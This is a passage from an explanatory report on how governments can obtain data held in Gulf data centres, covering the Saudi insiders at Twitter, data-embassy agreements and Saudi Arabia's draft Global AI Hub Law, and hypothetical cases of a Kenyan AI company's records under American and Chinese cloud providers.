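The zones' data protection rules apply to companies established there even when they process data outside the zone. For example, a cloud company registered in Abu Dhabi Global Market must follow the zone's rules on personal data when it uses servers at a desert site elsewhere in the country. The site's landlord may be subject only to federal law, and officials can choose to approach the landlord first.

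### Saudi agents inside Twitter

Governments can also get account records by recruiting someone who already has access. Saudi officials did this at Twitter, now X, in 2014 and 2015. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. An aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, gave Abouammo a luxury watch and arranged payments to a Lebanese bank account. Abouammo looked up the email address and phone number behind an account that criticised the Saudi royal family.

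The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer who maintained Twitter's systems, and his job gave him no reason to look at users' details. American prosecutors say he opened the records of more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015, including email addresses, telephone numbers and network addresses. Saudi police had made emergency requests to Twitter about at least 33 of the accounts, so the kingdom was seeking data through official requests and through Alzabarah at the same time.

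In December 2015 Twitter confronted Alzabarah and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Prosecutors charged him in 2019, along with a man they accused of acting as a go-between, but neither has stood trial. Abouammo did, and in August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and of other offences including money laundering. A judge later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. The Supreme Court then agreed to consider whether prosecutors had tried one charge, for falsifying a record, in the wrong place, which is a separate question from whether he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

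The stolen data could identify people who wrote anonymously, although it contained none of the users' private messages as far as the charges show. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Red Crescent worker in Riyadh, had run a satirical account. Saudi officers arrested him in 2018, and a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. His family believe the breach exposed him, but no court has established the connection.

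Twitter's servers were outside Saudi Arabia and no Saudi order covered the 6,000 accounts. The law on jurisdiction would not have protected them. A system that kept an engineer out of records he didn't need, or raised an alarm after he opened the first few dozen, might have helped. G42's staff screening and access logs could serve that purpose, but the published descriptions present them as controls on American technology. Reviewers who use the logs to catch an engineer helping a Chinese chip buyer will catch one helping a security service only if they treat that as a breach too.

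### Data embassies

Gulf governments know that foreign customers may not trust their courts and police. Their answer is the data embassy, a data centre where, by agreement, the contents are governed by another country's law. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such agreement in 2017. Estonia feared that a cyberattack or an invasion could destroy the registers its government depends on, so it keeps copies in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state. Luxembourg officials may not enter Estonia's rooms without permission, and the agreement protects the equipment and data from search and seizure. Monaco later made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

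Before that, Estonia had tested copies of two government websites on Microsoft's cloud. The Luxembourg version avoids most of the problems an American provider would bring, because Estonia controls its own systems there and rents the space from the Luxembourg government, which has promised to stay out.

Bahrain extended the idea to private customers with a 2018 law on cloud services for foreign parties. If the Bahraini government recognises a customer's country for this purpose, that country's law governs the customer's content in designated Bahraini data centres. The country's courts and authorities can issue orders to the provider, and Bahraini courts can help to enforce them.

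Saudi Arabia proposed a broader system in April 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would create three kinds of hub, each either a whole data centre or a separate part of one. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), an analysis by an international law firm, and a summary by another firm, Reed Smith, set out the differences:

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
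| Operator | A foreign government, the "guest country" | A company that has an agreement with the Saudi regulator and an arrangement with the guest country | A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia and approved by the regulator |
| Data | The guest government's own | Data and services that the company hosts | The provider's customers' data |
| Governing law | The guest country's | The guest country's | The law of a "designated foreign state", where the customers are domiciled |
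| Role of Saudi courts | Very limited, since staff and premises have protections like a diplomatic mission's | Less clear, because the draft does not say plainly whether the same protections apply | Saudi courts and authorities can help enforce the foreign state's orders |
| Saudi exceptions | The cabinet can end the arrangement to protect safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations end | The same | The same, and Saudi authorities can intervene when activity threatens the national interest |

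If Saudi Arabia ended an arrangement, the draft would generally preserve its protections for 120 days so that customers could move their data. Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, notes that the termination notice could allow longer. Most companies could copy their files within 120 days, but a customer that needed several thousand replacement chips might not find them in that time. Customers would also be relying on the government to honour the protections after it had decided that the hub threatened its security.

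A virtual hub could make some customers less safe. Suppose a Kenyan opposition group hosts its membership list in Riyadh under a virtual hub that applies Kenyan law. A Kenyan court could issue a binding order for the list, and Saudi authorities would help enforce it. An ordinary Saudi contract might have protected the group better, because Kenya would first have had to ask Saudi Arabia for help.

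The draft had not become law by January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026), and it was still not law in May, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) describes a series of new Saudi policies on AI and data in the months to July, so the delay doesn't reflect a general lack of interest in regulating the field.

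G42 is selling a similar idea under the name "digital embassies". Semafor reports that the company wants foreign governments to keep data on its infrastructure under their own laws, both as a precaution against natural disasters and cybercrime and because energy and land are cheaper in the UAE. The March attacks have weakened the safety argument, because a government that wants to keep a backup of its land register there now has to consider the risk of missile strikes.

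If a foreign ministry runs its work on American chips in G42's regulated environment, G42 logs that use, partly for the US government. Information about the ministry's computing use might therefore go to another government even if the law of the ministry's own country governs its files. Any embassy agreement would need to specify who can see those logs.

### Whether an embassy agreement binds the home state

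Under the ordinary law of treaties, an agreement between Kenya and Saudi Arabia does not bind the United States without its consent. If an American company ran the hub and could open the files, a US court could order it to produce them under the CLOUD Act. The judge would weigh Saudi Arabia's promise to Kenya as a foreign interest.

A private hub has the best chance in that contest because its records belong to a foreign government, and American courts give foreign states protections that companies don't have. The United States is also party to the main treaty on diplomatic relations, which makes a diplomatic mission's archives inviolable wherever they are. But a national tax register in a rented data centre is not obviously a mission's archive, and calling the building an embassy does not settle the question.

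State ownership does not always protect a provider from an American subpoena. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld contempt penalties of $50,000 a day against an unnamed company, owned by a foreign state, that had refused a grand jury subpoena. The company argued that its own country's law barred disclosure. It also claimed immunity, but the court found that an exception for commercial activity applied. Humain, which the Saudi state owns, or G42, which a senior Emirati official controls, could therefore face an American subpoena for a customer's bills if it had sufficient contacts with the United States.

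A data embassy can be protected from the provider's home state in two ways. The home state can join the embassy agreement and promise not to use its orders against data there, though no Gulf state is known to have obtained that promise from the United States. Or the guest country can run the systems itself, as Estonia does, so that the foreign provider has nothing readable to hand over. A guest country that rents an American cloud service and lets the provider hold the keys has neither protection.

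### A Kenyan company in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a company in Nairobi trains a model to recognise crop diseases. It rents 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, from an American provider. An Emirati company operates the machines and the building in Abu Dhabi that houses them. The American provider has its own copy of the ownership checks, sends the bills from the United States and manages the encryption keys. The Kenyan company's staff also use a chatbot from a different American company, which stores their prompts in the United States.

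If the chips are Nvidia H100s, they supply about 15.8 million TPP, the American measure of computing power. That is above the 12 million limit for customers with a Chinese parent company. The Kenyan company has no Chinese parent, so it needs no licence under that rule, but the operator has to check, which is largely why the ownership file exists.

| Record | UAE | United States | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
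| Ownership file, held by the operator and the provider | Order to the operator in Abu Dhabi | Probably a court order to the provider in a criminal case; export officials can also press the operator for it | Kenya's own company records, or an order to the company |
| Bills, held by the provider in the United States | Order to the operator for its usage logs; request to the provider for the rest, which it may answer voluntarily | Subpoena to the provider; probably a national security letter in a spying or terrorism case | Order to the company for its invoices, or a request to the provider |
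| Prompts, held by the chatbot company in the United States | Request to the US government | Warrant; possibly a Section 702 directive | Order to the company for chats it can retrieve, or a request to the US government |
| Model weights, on disks in Abu Dhabi | Order to the operator, or seizure of the disks | Warrant to the provider | Order to the company to download them |

The United States has a legal way to obtain every record, but in an ordinary criminal case it needs a judge's approval for the most valuable ones. It could obtain the bills with a subpoena, without notifying Kenya. A Section 702 directive would not require a judge to rule on this customer, but a private crop-disease company does not easily fit the approved intelligence categories.

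The UAE has physical access that a US warrant can't provide. Its police can seize the disks, and its officials can order the operator to copy traffic or let technicians into the building. But a seized disk is useful only to someone who can decrypt it, and in this case the American provider has the keys. The provider would argue that US law forbids it to give Emirati police the model weights, because they probably count as content. The law doesn't protect billing records in the same way, so the provider could hand them over voluntarily.

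Conversely, if the UAE forbade the provider to send the weights abroad, an American judge might still enforce the warrant, and a secrecy order could keep the company in Nairobi from learning about the case.

Kenya can get a lot of information without contacting either country. Kenyan companies must report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the government. Under the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018, Kenyan police can also ask a court to order a person in Kenya to produce data they possess or control. An engineer in Nairobi who can log in and download the weights has such control. The drawback for the police is that the order alerts the company to the investigation.

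The same Kenyan statute covers subscriber information held by providers that offer services in Kenya. An American cloud company with an office in Nairobi would find an order for this information harder to ignore than one with only a website. It could provide the customer's name and payment details without breaking the American ban on disclosing content. To get prompts, Kenyan police would normally have to make a formal request through the US government and meet American standards.

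The company could keep its own encryption keys, which would protect the stored weights except while the machines were working on them. That would change only one of the four rows. The company could also limit what the chatbot record contains by telling staff not to enter commercial secrets, which costs less than encryption but is harder to enforce.

### The same company with a Chinese provider

Switching from an American cloud provider to a Chinese one could limit which chips are available, because the US requires a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is in the UAE. The US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this requirement in May 2026 after some confusion about what it was enforcing, according to Mondaq. A Chinese cloud in Abu Dhabi might therefore offer older American chips or Chinese ones. Chinese chips may still attract American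 interest, because the bureau warned in 2025 that using Huawei's advanced Ascend chips could breach US export controls.

In this hypothetical case, the Emirati operator and American chatbot stay the same, and the provider has obtained suitable chips lawfully. The provider's parent company is in Hangzhou, where engineers can log in to the billing system and the machines in Abu Dhabi.

| Record | China | United States | UAE and Kenya |
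|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership file and bills | Police or security demand to the parent, with no court order required by the articles on cooperation | Subpoena or court order if the provider has enough contacts with the United States; otherwise perhaps records from banks or chip suppliers | Same local routes, but requests for records kept in China now need Chinese cooperation |
| Prompts to the American chatbot | No direct route through the cloud provider | Warrant, and possibly Section 702, as before | As before |
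| Model weights | Demand to the parent if its staff can open or decrypt them | Warrant only if the provider is within US jurisdiction; enforcement may be difficult | UAE order or seizure; Kenyan order to the company |

China could obtain three of the records through people in Hangzhou who can open them. Its access would be less certain if only staff in Abu Dhabi could open them, so the Kenyan company should ask where the administrators work as well as where the data is stored.

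When a Chinese provider holds the records, the United States loses its easiest target for an order, but it may still be able to pursue the case. If the provider refused to comply, prosecutors could turn to a bank that handles its dollar transactions or to an American supplier that has a copy of the ownership file.

China's blocking law would cover an ownership file stored in Hangzhou but generally not the operator's copy in Abu Dhabi. Kenyan police investigating a fraud in Nairobi would therefore do better to ask the UAE for help.

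The UAE would face one less legal obstacle to obtaining a customer's model weights from a Chinese provider without significant American business, because only an American provider could cite US law when refusing to decrypt them for Emirati police. The Chinese provider might still refuse, but the customer could not count on a dispute between two governments to delay disclosure.

The prompts are unaffected because they belong to a separate service. If the staff instead ran one of DeepSeek's published models on the rented machines, the prompts would stay in Abu Dhabi with the weights. The Emirati operator could then receive an order for both, and so could the cloud provider's parent in Hangzhou if its engineers had the keys.
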